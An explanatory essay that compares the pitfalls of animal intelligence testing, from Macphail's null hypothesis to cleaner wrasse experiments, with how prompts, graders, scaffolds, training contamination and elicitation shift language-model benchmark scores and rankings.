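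Bastos and Taylor (2020), in *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, interpret this kind of evidence differently. Several mammals pass visible displacement tests but fail invisible ones. Bastos and Taylor treat the visible test as a baseline, an easier task that shows whether an animal can cope with the testing procedure. They argue that if an animal passes the baseline, its failure on the harder test probably reflects a limit in what it understands.

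For dogs, the visible test is a fair baseline for the invisible one only if it also includes the container. Otherwise a dog can pass the visible test and fail the invisible one because the container distracts it. Bastos and Taylor also discuss a task in which an experimenter hides food under one of two cups and then swaps the cups. Dogs either fail this task or may succeed by simpler learned strategies. But an attraction to containers can't easily explain the failures, because a dog that followed the right cup would find the food. Both sides may be partly right, since dogs may know that a hidden object still exists and yet be poor at working out where it has gone.

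### Goldfish and smaller rewards

In 1942 Leo Crespi trained rats to run down an alley for 256 food pellets, then cut the reward to 16. The rats soon ran more slowly than rats that had only ever received 16. They seemed disappointed, which would mean they had expected the larger reward.

In 1967 Lowes and Bitterman ran a similar test on goldfish, training them to swim for 40 worms and then giving them 4. The fish did not slow down. The amount of food did matter to goldfish, because fish that received 4 worms throughout swam more slowly than fish that received 40. Macphail explains that Bitterman took the result as evidence of a major difference in kind between goldfish and rats. He argued that goldfish learn only to connect a situation with an action, as Thorndike had proposed for all animals, whereas rats can also connect one stimulus with another, such as the alley with a large meal, and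 can therefore expect things.

Bitterman later disproved this himself in a three-stage experiment. Goldfish first earned food by nosing a target that showed a white line on a coloured background. A fish might see a horizontal line on red and a vertical line on green. It then learned to choose between the two lines on a black background, with food for, say, the horizontal one. Finally, it learned to choose between red and green with no lines. If the fish had connected the horizontal line with red in the first stage, it should now learn faster when red was correct than when green was. Goldfish did learn faster when red was correct, so they can form connections between stimuli.

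Rats don't always slow down when their reward gets worse. In an alley, rats switched from a strong sugar solution to a weak one ran no more slowly than rats that had always received the weak one. An experimenter who ran only this test would have concluded that rats respond like goldfish. The effect did appear when experimenters measured how the rats drank or pressed a bar. Rats aged 24 or 25 days showed a large effect with milk as the reward but only a marginal one with food pellets. In 17-day-old pups, the effect appeared in how quickly they attached to a nipple but not in how fast they ran.

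None of this shows that goldfish react to a smaller reward as rats do. Two studies, published in 1977 and 1979, reported that they do, but Macphail thought the studies' recording methods and statistics were weak. The difference in behaviour remained after the theory that first explained it was dropped. Bitterman's new explanation was that a fish's memory of past rewards does not control what it does to earn the next one.

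### Macphail's null hypothesis

In 1985 Macphail proposed that nonhuman vertebrates are equal in intellect, and he defended the proposal in 1987. He called it a null hypothesis, meaning an assumption of no difference that researchers keep until the evidence goes against it. Under this hypothesis, species have neither qualitative differences, in which one has a mechanism another lacks, nor quantitative ones, in which one uses a shared mechanism more efficiently. Macphail attributed humans' advantage to a special ability to acquire language. The physiologist H. B. Barlow objected in a published reply that psychologists had no agreed scale of intelligence, so they could not say whether quantitative differences existed.

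Macphail also argued that successes and failures are not equally informative. If a chimpanzee fetches a box and stands on it to reach a banana, we still don't know whether a pigeon could do the same. Someone first has to design a suitable version for pigeons, and only their failure on it could be evidence that the species differ. In 1984 Robert Epstein and colleagues gave pigeons a version of the problem, and the pigeons solved it.

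This argument is clearly right about species that nobody has tested, but it is less convincing about the successes. Colombo and Scarf quote Gordon Gallup's objection that an animal trained step by step to copy another's behaviour may not be doing it for the same reason. A success can also be false, as when pigeons seemed to match yellow and blue. If researchers question every failure and accept every success, they will tend to conclude that species are equal whether or not they are.

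### Can the hypothesis be refuted?

A species' failure on a test supports a difference in intelligence only if contextual variables don't explain the failure, and Macphail admitted that no one can list all of those variables. A defender of his hypothesis could therefore respond to any failure by naming another one. Zentall, who is sympathetic to Macphail, asks how an experimenter can ever know that the conditions are ideal for a species.

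Macphail said he would accept a difference between species only if one species kept failing as experimenters systematically varied the test conditions. He acknowledged that some proposed differences had experimental support but thought none was backed by enough of these failures, though he did not say how many would be enough.

Tests of *symmetry* in pigeons show why it is hard to know when to stop blaming test conditions for an animal's failure. A pigeon learns to choose B when it sees A, and the experimenter then checks whether it will choose A when it sees B. Early experiments found little sign of symmetry. One team suspected that the pigeons were confused because the stimuli appeared in new positions during the test, but pigeons trained with the stimuli in many positions still failed. That would have been a reasonable point to stop blaming the conditions, but B had also never appeared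 *before* A in training. When a later experimenter gave pigeons trials in which each stimulus could come first or second, the birds showed clear symmetry.

Although a researcher can't rule out every variable, repeated failures can still be informative. Suppose the odds are even that a species has some ability. If it does, assume that each new version of the test has a probability *q* of revealing it, unless all the versions share an obstacle that nobody has noticed, which has probability *h*. The probability that a species has the ability after failing *n* versions is

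$$\frac{L}{1+L}, \qquad L = h + (1-h)(1-q)^n.$$

With *q* = 0.2 and no shared obstacle, this probability falls to about 10% after 10 failures and 1% after 20. If *h* is 0.1, the probability is still about 10% after 20 failures and never falls below 9%. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show that a few tests that differ in important ways can be better evidence than many that share the same possible flaw. In the symmetry experiments, for example, varying the positions of the stimuli did not control for the order in which they appeared.

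Bastos and Taylor recommend baselines partly because they can reveal a shared obstacle. A study of 36 species tested self-control by having an experimenter hide food in one place several times, then move it to another while the animal watched. The animal had to resist returning to the old place. New Caledonian crows did poorly on this task when they had no experience following human hands. After training in which they watched hands move food among several cups, they did about as well as great apes. Bastos and Taylor also recommend Bayesian statistics, which can help show whether animals perform at chance or the experiment was too small to tell, but can't show what caused a failure.

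An animal's errors can sometimes show why it scored poorly. Mustafar, Harvey and colleagues (2018), in *Divergent Solutions to Visual Problem Solving across Mammalian Species*, gave two monkeys, six tree shrews and four rats the same task of picking out a flickering light from two steady ones. When the steady lights were much dimmer than the flickering one, the rats learned more slowly, but the species did not differ reliably in their best scores. When all the lights were equally bright, the rats fell far behind. Their errors showed something that final scores alone would not have, which is that they mostly stopped using the lights and went back to favouring certain positions. This suggests that the rats, which are active mainly at night, had trouble with the visual demands of the task.

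In their most ambitious reply to Macphail, Bastos and Taylor argue that if contextual variables explain all the differences between species, distant relatives should differ most, because tests are harder to adapt across very different bodies and senses. Yet great apes, parrots and crows pass several of the same difficult tests, while closer relatives of each fail them. This is good evidence against a simple version of Macphail's view, but evolutionary distance is only a rough guide to how well a test suits an animal. A test that involves watching a person hide food may suit a parrot better than a mammal that relies on smell.

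In 2021 Frontiers in Psychology published a collection of papers on Macphail's hypothesis. Its editors, Colombo, Scarf and Zentall, reported that virtually all the papers supported his claim that species do not differ qualitatively, but most rejected his claim that they do not differ quantitatively. Whether a quantitative difference appears depends partly on the measure, because distantly related species often reach similar final scores, but some reach them faster or under a wider range of conditions.

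### The amount of adjustment as a measure

Colombo and Scarf argue that the main difference in intelligence among animals is "the degree to which one must account for contextual variables". A monkey learns the matching rule with two stimuli and one response to the sample, while a pigeon needs three stimuli and many pecks. In their view, the monkey succeeds under more conditions because its behaviour is more flexible, and flexibility is central to intelligence.

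For a single task, an experimenter could measure the share of conditions under which each species learns the rule. The experimenter would need to decide in advance which range of peck counts and numbers of training stimuli to test, and confirm that both species see the stimuli well. If pigeons succeeded under far fewer conditions than the other species, that would be evidence about how readily they learn to match that a single score could not provide.

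The proposal mostly restates the problem when used as a general scale of intelligence. Gibbons needed raised strings because of their fingers, so that adjustment is not evidence about their intellect. To count only the adjustments that reflect intelligence, a researcher would have to know which ones just compensate for hands, eyes or appetite, and that is what the dispute over contextual variables was about.

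The result would also depend on which conditions the researcher included. Suppose species A succeeds in 8 of 10 visual versions of a task and 2 of 10 versions that use smell, while species B succeeds in 3 of the visual versions and 9 of the smell versions. A leads by 80% to 30% on the visual versions, but B leads by 60% to 50% on all twenty. People usually designed these tests around sight and hands, so it isn't surprising that other primates need fewer adjustments.

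Honeybees also make it hard to rank species by how many adjustments they need. Colombo and Scarf report that bees learned to match easily, transferred perfectly to new stimuli and even applied the rule across senses, which nobody has shown in non-human primates. Counting adjustments would seem to put bees above pigeons on this task, but the experimenters used a Y-shaped maze in which a bee met the sample in the stem before it reached the choices in the arms. This separated the sample from the choices, much as the 20 pecks did for pigeons. Whether the bees needed no adjustment or had one built into the maze depends on which version of the task counts as standard.

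## How test conditions change the scores and the order of AI models

Incidental demands of a test can affect language models' scores, much as appetite and eyesight can affect animals' scores. A change in test conditions can shift the models' scores with or without changing their order. As the worked example in the first section showed, a demand that two models meet equally well lowers both scores but does not change their order. A ranking may therefore change less when every model loses thirty points than when one of two closely scored models loses two.

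### Smaller models lose more

Young children often fail a test because they misunderstand the question or can't keep several things in mind, then pass a simpler version. Hu and Frank (2024) applied this idea from developmental psychology to language models in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*. They predicted that demands incidental to the ability being tested would lower the scores of small or lightly trained models more than those of large ones.

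They tested 13 open models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, on the same material in a more demanding and a less demanding way. For word prediction, they gave each model a short passage without its last word. In the less demanding version, they read off the probability the model assigned to the missing word. In the more demanding version, they first asked the model in English which word was most likely to come next, so it had to interpret a question as well as predict a word. They made a similar comparison with grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. For two kinds of reasoning problem, they compared having the model write an answer with having it choose from fixed answers.

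Models generally scored lower on the more demanding versions, and the gap tended to be smaller for larger models. For answers marked right or wrong, Hu and Frank measured the gap in log odds, a scale on which a rise from 50% to 60% counts about as much as a rise from 90% to 93%. This makes it less likely that the gap shrank only because large models were close to full marks. Model size had a statistically significant effect on the gap for word prediction (p = 0.005), analogies (p = 0.009) and, barely, grammar (p = 0.046), but not for problems with a tempting wrong answer. Hu and Frank also tested one model on analogies and word prediction at ten points in its training, and its abilities showed up earlier on the less demanding tests.

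This result concerns the size of the gaps between models and doesn't imply that their order is wrong. If the larger of two models is also the better one, a demand that lowers the smaller model's score more only exaggerates the lead. The order changes when the smaller model has more of the ability but the demand lowers its score below the larger model's. Hu and Frank did not look for such cases. They also used only base models, which have not been trained further to follow instructions, so having to interpret a question probably lowers the scores of today's commercial models less.

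Later work did find that the order changed. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) compared five prompting methods on six models. With the best prompt, average accuracy rose by 6%, and the ranking changed on five of seven benchmarks. Smaller open models gained more than the reasoning model o3 Mini. On three benchmarks, Qwen3 4B finished slightly ahead of Llama 3.3 70B, a model about 18 times its size. These results fit Hu and Frank's prediction, but choosing the best of several results favors lucky ones, and a slight lead could also be luck.

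### Tokens, answer formats and graders

Voudouris and colleagues cite an experiment on splitting numbers into tokens, which is evidence about the level of scores. Cutting 1234567 into groups of three from the left produces 123, 456 and 7, which don't line up with the thousands and millions as the groups cut from the right do (1, 234 and 567). Two models that cut numbers in the same way may lose about the same number of points. If they cut numbers differently, a test of long sums partly compares their ways of cutting. To see how often this changes the order of models, an experimenter could run every model on the same sums with and without commas in the numbers.

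Models must also give their answers in the right format, because a program usually does the marking. Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 81.3% relied at least partly on exact matching, which can give a correct answer no credit if the wording or layout is wrong. Bean and colleagues recommend testing the format separately and allowing retries, so that testers can tell a formatting error from a wrong answer.

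Other benchmarks (17.1%) use a language model as a judge, which also needs instructions. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports an experiment in which one judge model assessed four models under five rewordings of the same instructions. On a reading-comprehension task, GPT-4o ranged from first to third place and Qwen3.6-Plus from first to fourth. The rank correlation between rewordings, Kendall's tau, was 0.18. Tau is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair of models and averages 0 when they are unrelated. Here, 0.18 means that two rewordings typically disagreed about two or three of the six pairs. If the four models were nearly tied on this task, small changes in the judge's scores would be enough to cause that disagreement. On two other tasks the order was more stable, although the leader still changed.

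*Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reports a less alarming result for Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a judge picks the better of two models' answers. Changing the judge's instructions mostly moved verdicts into or out of a tie. Three of the changes reversed the winner on between 2.9% and 5.1% of the prompts, but some of this was because a judge sometimes reverses its verdict even when rerun with the same instructions. Giving the judge a set of criteria caused 3.3 percentage points more reversals than a rerun did, while describing the job as coding assistance made no clear difference.

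Reversed verdicts on individual prompts don't necessarily change a ranking. If 5% of verdicts flip, half in each direction, the totals stay the same. But if they all flip towards one model, its share of wins rises by five points, which could easily change the order of models with similar scores.

Even a reliable grader can produce misleading scores if the answer key is wrong. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, gave 117 people items from nine benchmarks on topics such as morality, irony and social situations. On average, people agreed with the key 69.7% of the time. On a test of whether remarks are supportive, they agreed with it 45% of the time, less than the 50% expected from guessing. The key for that test classes "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" as unsupportive, but people gave it an average of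 69 out of 100 for supportiveness. On such items, a model earns points by matching the opinion of whoever wrote the key. This result casts doubt on what the scores measure, but Ying and colleagues chose subjective topics on purpose and did not check whether better keys would change the order of the models.

### Prompt wording and the middle of the table

*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, tested 15 models with three versions of the prompt. Some models moved by up to seven places in the overall ranking. Most of the movement happened in the middle, where scores were so close that a change of 0.01 or 0.02 could move a model several places. The strongest and weakest groups stayed separate under all three prompts. On a measure of how closely an answer resembles a reference text, a more specific prompt raised scores by 0.028 on average, compared with a spread of 0.121 between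 the best and worst models. A ranking like this can show that a model belongs in the top group, but not that the sixth model is better than the ninth.

Benchmark papers seldom give readers enough information to see this. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that 16% had uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. To select the benchmarks, they narrowed down 46,114 conference papers with keywords and a small language model, then had 29 experts read the remaining papers. The experts answered a fixed list of questions about each benchmark they kept. The questions left room for judgement. On a sample of 46 papers that two experts read, agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The 16% is therefore approximate, but the true share is very unlikely to be a majority.

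Ordinary error bars would only partly help, because they usually show only how much scores might vary with a different choice of questions. If a tester uses one prompt throughout, the error bars don't include the variation that other prompts might cause. The tester would need to run several prompts to measure it.

The problem grows when developers can choose their own prompts. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) examines six embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that software can compare their meanings. By giving one model its best prompt and its rivals their worst, the experimenters could bring any of the six to first place, including the one that normally came last. That is an upper bound, since developers don't choose their rivals' prompts. When the rivals kept their default prompts, the changes were smaller, but one model still rose from fifth place to third. A developer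 could cause such a rise without meaning to cheat, by reporting the prompt that had worked best.

### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published the paper *The Illusion of Thinking*, which some readers took as proof that language models cannot reason. They tested reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, on four puzzles of adjustable size. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves. In another, River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. The models had to list every move, and a program checked the list.

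The models solved small puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell almost to zero. Near that point they also started to write out less of their reasoning, although they had plenty of room to write more. Giving them the method for solving the puzzle made no real difference.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blamed the test. River Crossing with six or more pairs and a three-seat boat has no solution, so the program had marked models wrong for failing to do the impossible. Lawsen also estimated that each Tower of Hanoi move takes about 10 tokens to write. Thirteen disks would then need

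$$10 \times (2^{13} - 1) = 81{,}910$$

tokens, and the limit was about 64,000. Some models had even broken off with a remark that they wanted to keep the answer short. But the same formula gives only 2,550 tokens for eight disks, and Lawsen acknowledged that most models had collapsed before they reached nine. His explanation was that models misjudge how much room they have and stop too soon.

Shojaee and colleagues revised the paper, dropping Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. They described those River Crossing puzzles as less suitable for testing planning, not as impossible. Most of the collapse remained. In Hanoi with eight disks, the first wrong move came at around move 40 of 255, and stopping early to save space can't explain a wrong move. The models also did badly on River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves to solve.

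*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested the output limit more directly with another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each request asked for only a few moves and started from the position where the previous one had ended. The model still failed consistently with about eight or more disks. However, it reliably succeeded on solvable River Crossing puzzles with up to 100 pairs and a boat for four.

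That success is less impressive than it sounds, because with four seats one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the other pairs over one by one. No actor ever leaves their agent, and moving 100 pairs takes 197 crossings of the same routine. The model did worst with five pairs and three seats, where very few solutions exist, so the number of pairs is a poor guide to how hard the puzzle is.

Once the impossible and oversized puzzles are removed, much of the remaining disagreement is about what counts as reasoning. Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, and they did very well, though he ran few trials. Those models could produce the method, perhaps because this well-known program was in their training data. If the test is meant to measure knowing how to solve the puzzle, writing out the 255 moves that eight disks require is incidental. Shojaee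 and colleagues count reliable execution of steps as part of reasoning, so for them it is part of what the test should measure. *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, a Communications of the ACM article that sided with Apple, conceded that many people make mistakes with eight disks, but few would conclude from those mistakes that the people cannot reason.

*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) supports the view that errors in execution explain a large part of models' failure on the puzzle. The experimenters shuffled the labels on ten disks so that a memorised solution would not help, and told the model which disk to move at each step. Accuracy still collapsed as the number of moves increased.

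Small errors in execution can make a model's score collapse suddenly as puzzles get longer, and can also change which model ranks first. Suppose a model picks the right method with probability *m* and carries out each move correctly with probability *p*, independently of the other moves. It solves a puzzle of *k* moves with probability *mp*<sup>*k*</sup>. In the table, Model C is better at picking the method (*m* = 0.95, *p* = 0.99) and Model D is better at carrying it out (*m* = 0.80, *p* = 0.999).

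| Disks | Moves | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 89% | 79% |
| 5 | 31 | 70% | 78% |
| 8 | 255 | 7% | 62% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0% | 29% |

Model C scores higher than model D on the puzzle with three disks, but D scores higher with five or more. A tester measuring the ability to find the method would rank C first, but any puzzle whose solution takes long enough to write out would wrongly put D first.

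Shojaee and colleagues at Apple compared models with reasoning switched on and off, and found that the order of the two versions similarly changed with the size of the puzzle. The versions without reasoning did as well or better on the smallest puzzles, reasoning helped on middle-sized ones, and both versions failed on the largest. Larger puzzles also seem to have made each move less reliable, so a constant error rate per move is too simple an explanation. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake after move 100 with 10 disks but before move 50 with 12.

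Newer models get further as puzzles get harder, and which model does best depends on the puzzle. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested models including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro on nine puzzles at increasing difficulty. At the fourth level of the Tower of Hanoi, every model except Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 collapsed. GPT-5 Pro got furthest in the checkers-swapping puzzle and a logic puzzle, and only DeepSeek V3.2 solved the sixth level of Rubik's Cube. The marking may again explain some of these results, because a single formatting error fails the whole answer, and the program that checks the checkers puzzle accepts a jump over any piece, although the rules allow a jump only over the opposite colour.

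Companies have released stronger models since. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples. Those puzzles don't take hundreds of consecutive moves, so we can't infer from the score how Opus 5 would do on the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks. But the score does make it hard to argue that AI models are generally unable to reason.

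### The scaffold

In an agent test, a model works through a task in many steps, and its scaffold can help or hinder it at each one. *CheeseBench* (Bugaud, 2026) measured the scaffold's effect by giving language models nine tasks from rodent laboratories, including mazes and lever pressing. The model receives rewards and a map made of text characters but, like a rat, is not told the goal.

Bugaud varied the scaffold for one small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The model succeeded on 57% of trials when the scaffold showed it only its latest observation and action, and on 27% when it saw the last ten of each. It succeeded on 52% when it could choose up to four actions at a time. With up to sixteen, it succeeded on only 20%, because it had to plan a long way ahead without feedback. Asking it to reason step by step lowered its score from 47% to 32%.

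The full range, from 20% to 57%, probably overstates the effect of the scaffold. Three of these comparisons include a separate run of the default settings, and those runs scored 31%, 46% and 47%. If scores can differ by 15 points under identical settings, some of the other differences are noise as well. Bugaud, who used only 15 trials per task, advises readers to trust the direction of the effects more than their size.

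These results concern only one model's scores. Testing whether scaffolds also change the order of models would require running several models under each setting. Bugaud did this for one feature, the view of the maze. The main results use each model's score from its best view on each task. Counting only the view from above lowered scores by roughly 5 to 15 points but did not change the order of the open models.

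One task, the shuttle box, changed the usual order. In it, a signal warns the model to move to the other compartment before a penalty arrives. The open model Qwen2.5-VL-32B succeeded on 95% of trials, while most of the leading commercial models, which were better overall, succeeded on only 10% to 40%. Bugaud suspects that they were slower to act while the rewards were still unclear. If so, the limit of 50 steps per trial penalised caution, much as Harlow's task penalised monkeys for exploring.

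Long tasks remain difficult for much newer models, and the reason is not always clear. *Openhagen Worlds* (2026) presents simulated research projects with many stages. GPT-6.1 Sol solved most of the short projects but failed 32 times on the long ones, each time after using its whole budget. In 29 of those failures it had written fewer notes than its notebook could hold, so a bigger notebook would probably not have helped, though a bigger budget might have. The experimenters also ran a scripted solver on the same projects, a check that would have revealed the impossible puzzles in Apple's River Crossing test.

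### When the format is part of the job

Whether a demand is incidental depends on what the test is supposed to measure, and for many benchmarks that is undefined or disputed. Bean and colleagues found that 78.2% of the benchmarks they reviewed defined the ability being tested, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, so only about four in ten benchmarks had a widely accepted definition. For the rest, people can agree on the results and still disagree about whether a demand is incidental, as happened with the Tower of Hanoi.

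Someone choosing a model for a particular job can avoid most of this difficulty, because a format or scaffold the job requires is not an incidental demand. Removing it from the test would make the ranking less useful to them.

This is a good defence of ranking models by usefulness, but it doesn't apply to every buyer. If the top model ranks first because it works better with one scaffold, a buyer who uses a different scaffold has little reason to expect the same order. A buyer who can adapt the prompt and scaffold to the chosen model should compare models at their best settings instead of giving them all the same prompt.

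### Claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability

Developers also test whether a model can do something dangerous, such as carry out a cyberattack without help. Here, whether the model can do it at all matters much more than its rank. A developer who wants to show that it cannot has to rely on its failures as evidence.

A model's failure on a test is weak evidence that it lacks the ability. Macphail argued this about animals, and Hu and Frank argue it about children and language models. A model that fails a hacking test may lack the skill, but it may also have run out of steps or typed a command in a form that the scaffold rejected. As with the animal tests, repeating the test many times under the same conditions won't show which explanation is right.

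A model's score depends heavily on *elicitation*, the effort testers make to get its best performance through prompting, tools or further training. A failure is stronger evidence that the model lacks an ability if it persists across different scaffolds and much larger budgets, and if, according to the record, the model went wrong well before its budget ran out. Easier tests can also give a warning. A model that can't complete an attack but usually recognises the correct next step in a list may already have much of the necessary knowledge. Hu and Frank's training results suggest that success on the harder version may come later.

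A buyer can ignore an ability that appears only with a scaffold they won't use, but a safety tester cannot, because other people may choose the scaffold once the model is released. Attackers have limited time, money and skill, so a failed test can still be useful evidence if it covers the scaffolds and budgets a plausible attacker could use, with some margin for better ones that appear later. A developer can then defend the claim that the model failed under those conditions, which is narrower than the claim that it lacks the capability.

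## When one subject has met the problem before

Harlow's monkeys learned new problems much faster after practising on a few hundred others. Compared with unpractised monkeys of the same species, they would have looked far better at learning. Animals also come to a test with experience that no experimenter gave them. Raising the reward or changing the apparatus doesn't remove that experience, so prior experience is a separate cause of false rankings.

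### The cleaner wrasse and the apes

The bluestreak cleaner wrasse is a finger-length reef fish that eats parasites off other fish, called clients. Resident clients live near a single cleaner and have to wait their turn. Visitors come from farther away, can choose among several cleaners, and may leave if they have to wait. When a resident and a visitor arrive at the same time, a cleaner that serves the visitor first gets to feed on both, but one that starts with the resident may lose the visitor.

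Salwiczek, Prétôt and colleagues (2012), in *Adult Cleaner Wrasse Outperform Capuchin Monkeys, Chimpanzees and Orang-utans*, turned this choice into a laboratory task. The experimenter offered an animal two plates that looked different but held the same food. If the animal ate from the "ephemeral" plate first, it could then eat from the "permanent" one as well. If it started with the permanent plate, the experimenter removed the ephemeral one. This is harder than it sounds, because either choice brings the same food at first and they differ only in whether a second helping follows.

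Each animal had up to ten sessions of ten trials. To pass, most animals had to choose the ephemeral plate first on at least nine trials in one session, eight in each of two sessions in a row, or seven in each of three in a row. Animals that passed then faced a reversal, in which the plates swapped roles. Primates that failed got modified versions of the task, and those that eventually learned it went on to the reversal too.

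| Group | Tested | Learned within 100 trials | Took the reversal | Learned the reversal within 100 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult wrasse | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Juvenile wrasse | 7 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Chimpanzees | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Orang-utans | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Capuchins | 8 | 0 | 8 | 7 |

An animal that chose at random would meet the usual criterion within 100 trials about 14% of the time. Luck could easily account for the one successful juvenile, and less easily for the two chimpanzees, but not for all six adult wrasse. The limit of 100 trials favoured the wrasse a little, because Salwiczek and colleagues tested the adult fish first and chose that limit because all six had learned by then. But some capuchins had 140 trials in an early version of the task and were still choosing at random at the end.

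The capuchins did about as well as the fish on the reversal. By then the experimenters had adapted the procedure for the capuchins, for example by putting a barrier between the plates and shortening the wait between trials. The apes did worst, although apes usually do well at reversals. They seemed frustrated, hit or grabbed the trays, and often refused to take part. A ranking based on the first test would put adult wrasse above all three primates, while one based on the reversal would put wrasse and capuchins together above the apes.

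Salwiczek and colleagues credit the adult wrasse's success largely to experience in the wild. Adult cleaners deal with visitors about three times as often as juveniles do, and in one field study they had to choose between a visitor and a resident more than twice an hour. The primates were born in captivity, where keepers fed them several times a day, and they rarely had to catch food before it got away. The fish had never seen these plates, so they still had to learn which one would disappear. But they may have already learned on the reef that some food leaves if it has to wait, which the primates had to discover during the test.

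The difference between adult and juvenile wrasse fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. The juveniles' brains may not have matured enough for the task, and the juveniles also waited 30 minutes between trials instead of 15. Salwiczek and colleagues suggest testing adults raised in captivity without having to choose between visitors and residents, which would separate age from experience. They also tested two fish of a related species that roams in search of clients. One failed the first test and the other failed the reversal, but two fish are too few to show much, and the species may differ in what they inherit as well as what they learn.

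### The same fish on different reefs

Comparisons among cleaner wrasse provide better evidence about experience. Triki, Emery and colleagues (2020) explain in *Brain morphology predicts social intelligence in wild cleaner fish* that on reefs with many cleaners, visitors easily go elsewhere, but on reefs with few, they tend to wait, so serving visitors first helps a cleaner only on the crowded reefs. In earlier studies, cleaners from crowded reefs learned the plate task and cleaners from sparse ones failed it. When environmental disturbances cut cleaner numbers by 80%, the fish did worse on the task.

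An inherited difference between these groups is unlikely, because the fish drift in open water as larvae and have little choice about where they settle. A wrasse from a sparse reef may fail because it follows the rule that works at home. It may face the choice between a visitor and a resident 60 or more times a day on the reef, compared with 20 trials a day in the laboratory. Triki and colleagues conclude that when animals bring different experience to such a task, their scores are a poor guide to their intelligence. In their sample, fish with relatively large forebrains were more likely to follow the rule that worked best on their home reef, but no more likely to pass the test. That analysis covered only 18 fish, and the researchers reclassified the fish by whether they followed their local rule after seeing the first results, so the finding needs repeating.

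### Changed procedures and other species

Laurent Prétôt, Redouan Bshary and Sarah Brosnan later changed the task to see why monkeys had found it so hard. *From learning to reversal learning* (Prétôt, Miller and Leyden, 2025) reports that animals could solve it when the plates were easier to tell apart or when the experimenters removed misleading cues. Hiding the food seems to have helped capuchins, perhaps because the sight of food makes an animal grab before choosing. It did not help the wrasse. Three of eight wrasse from Moorea, in French Polynesia, learned within 100 trials with the food behind the plates, while nine of 14 had learned with the food in view. The gap between monkeys and fish may depend on whether they can see the food, although the samples are small.

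Pigeons, rats and humans have trouble with the original task. Grey parrots are the only other animals that have matched the wrasse on it, possibly because parrots and fish both take food with their mouths, one item at a time. If so, experience does not fully explain the wrasse's success. The humans' difficulty does not show that cleaner wrasse are more intelligent than people.

Prétôt and colleagues then tested 14 dottybacks, reef fish that hunt small prey and don't clean other fish. Three passed the plate task within 100 trials and two more within 200, but only one of those five passed the reversal. By my calculation above, guessing alone would let about two to four of 14 fish pass within 200 trials, depending on how one counts trials in which a fish made no choice. So there is little evidence that dottybacks as a group learned the task. This fits the view that cleaning experience matters,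 but the dottybacks came from a fish farm, and they differ from wild wrasse in ancestry and diet as well as upbringing.

### Apes and children

Upbringing may also affect comparisons between apes and humans. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave a large set of tests to chimpanzees, orang-utans and two-and-a-half-year-old children. The children and the chimpanzees did about equally well on tests about the physical world, such as judging quantities, but the children did much better on social tests, such as using someone's pointing to find a reward. Herrmann and colleagues took this as evidence that humans have evolved special social skills.

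David Leavens, Kim Bard and William Hopkins objected, in *The Mismeasure of Ape Social Cognition*, that such studies compare apes living in institutions with children raised in homes, so the scores could differ because of species, upbringing or both. The similar scores on the physical tests are some evidence that the apes' upbringing had not held them back generally. But they don't rule out a narrower effect on communication, since the children had been following adults' pointing since infancy. The objection also doesn't show that apes raised among attentive people would catch up with children. To find out, researchers would have to compare apes and children with much more similar upbringings.

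### Three ways a model can prepare for a test

Training is a language model's equivalent of an animal's upbringing, and it can prepare the model for a benchmark in three ways. The first is *contamination*, which means that the training data contain test items or close copies of them. The second is training on other tasks of the same kind, such as thousands of multiple-choice questions that aren't in the test. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) argues that this second practice is legitimate, or at least unavoidable. Third, a developer can optimise against a known test by keeping changes to the data or training that raise the model's score, without training on any test item.

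Anyone who has the training data can look for contamination directly. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, searching first for identical passages, then for near-duplicates, and then for items with the same meaning in different words. Outsiders rarely have the data to do this. *Language Model Developers Should Report Train-Test Overlap*, a position paper that examined 30 models, found that the developers of only nine had either released the training data or published statistics on its overlap with test sets.

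A tester who can't see a model's training data can still check whether the model recites test items, or whether it does better on items that resemble text it probably saw. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites a 2024 study that found performance gaps of 32% to 62.5% on two older programming benchmarks between the problems most and least similar to training data. Such a gap suggests contamination but doesn't prove it, since problems that appear often online may also be easier.

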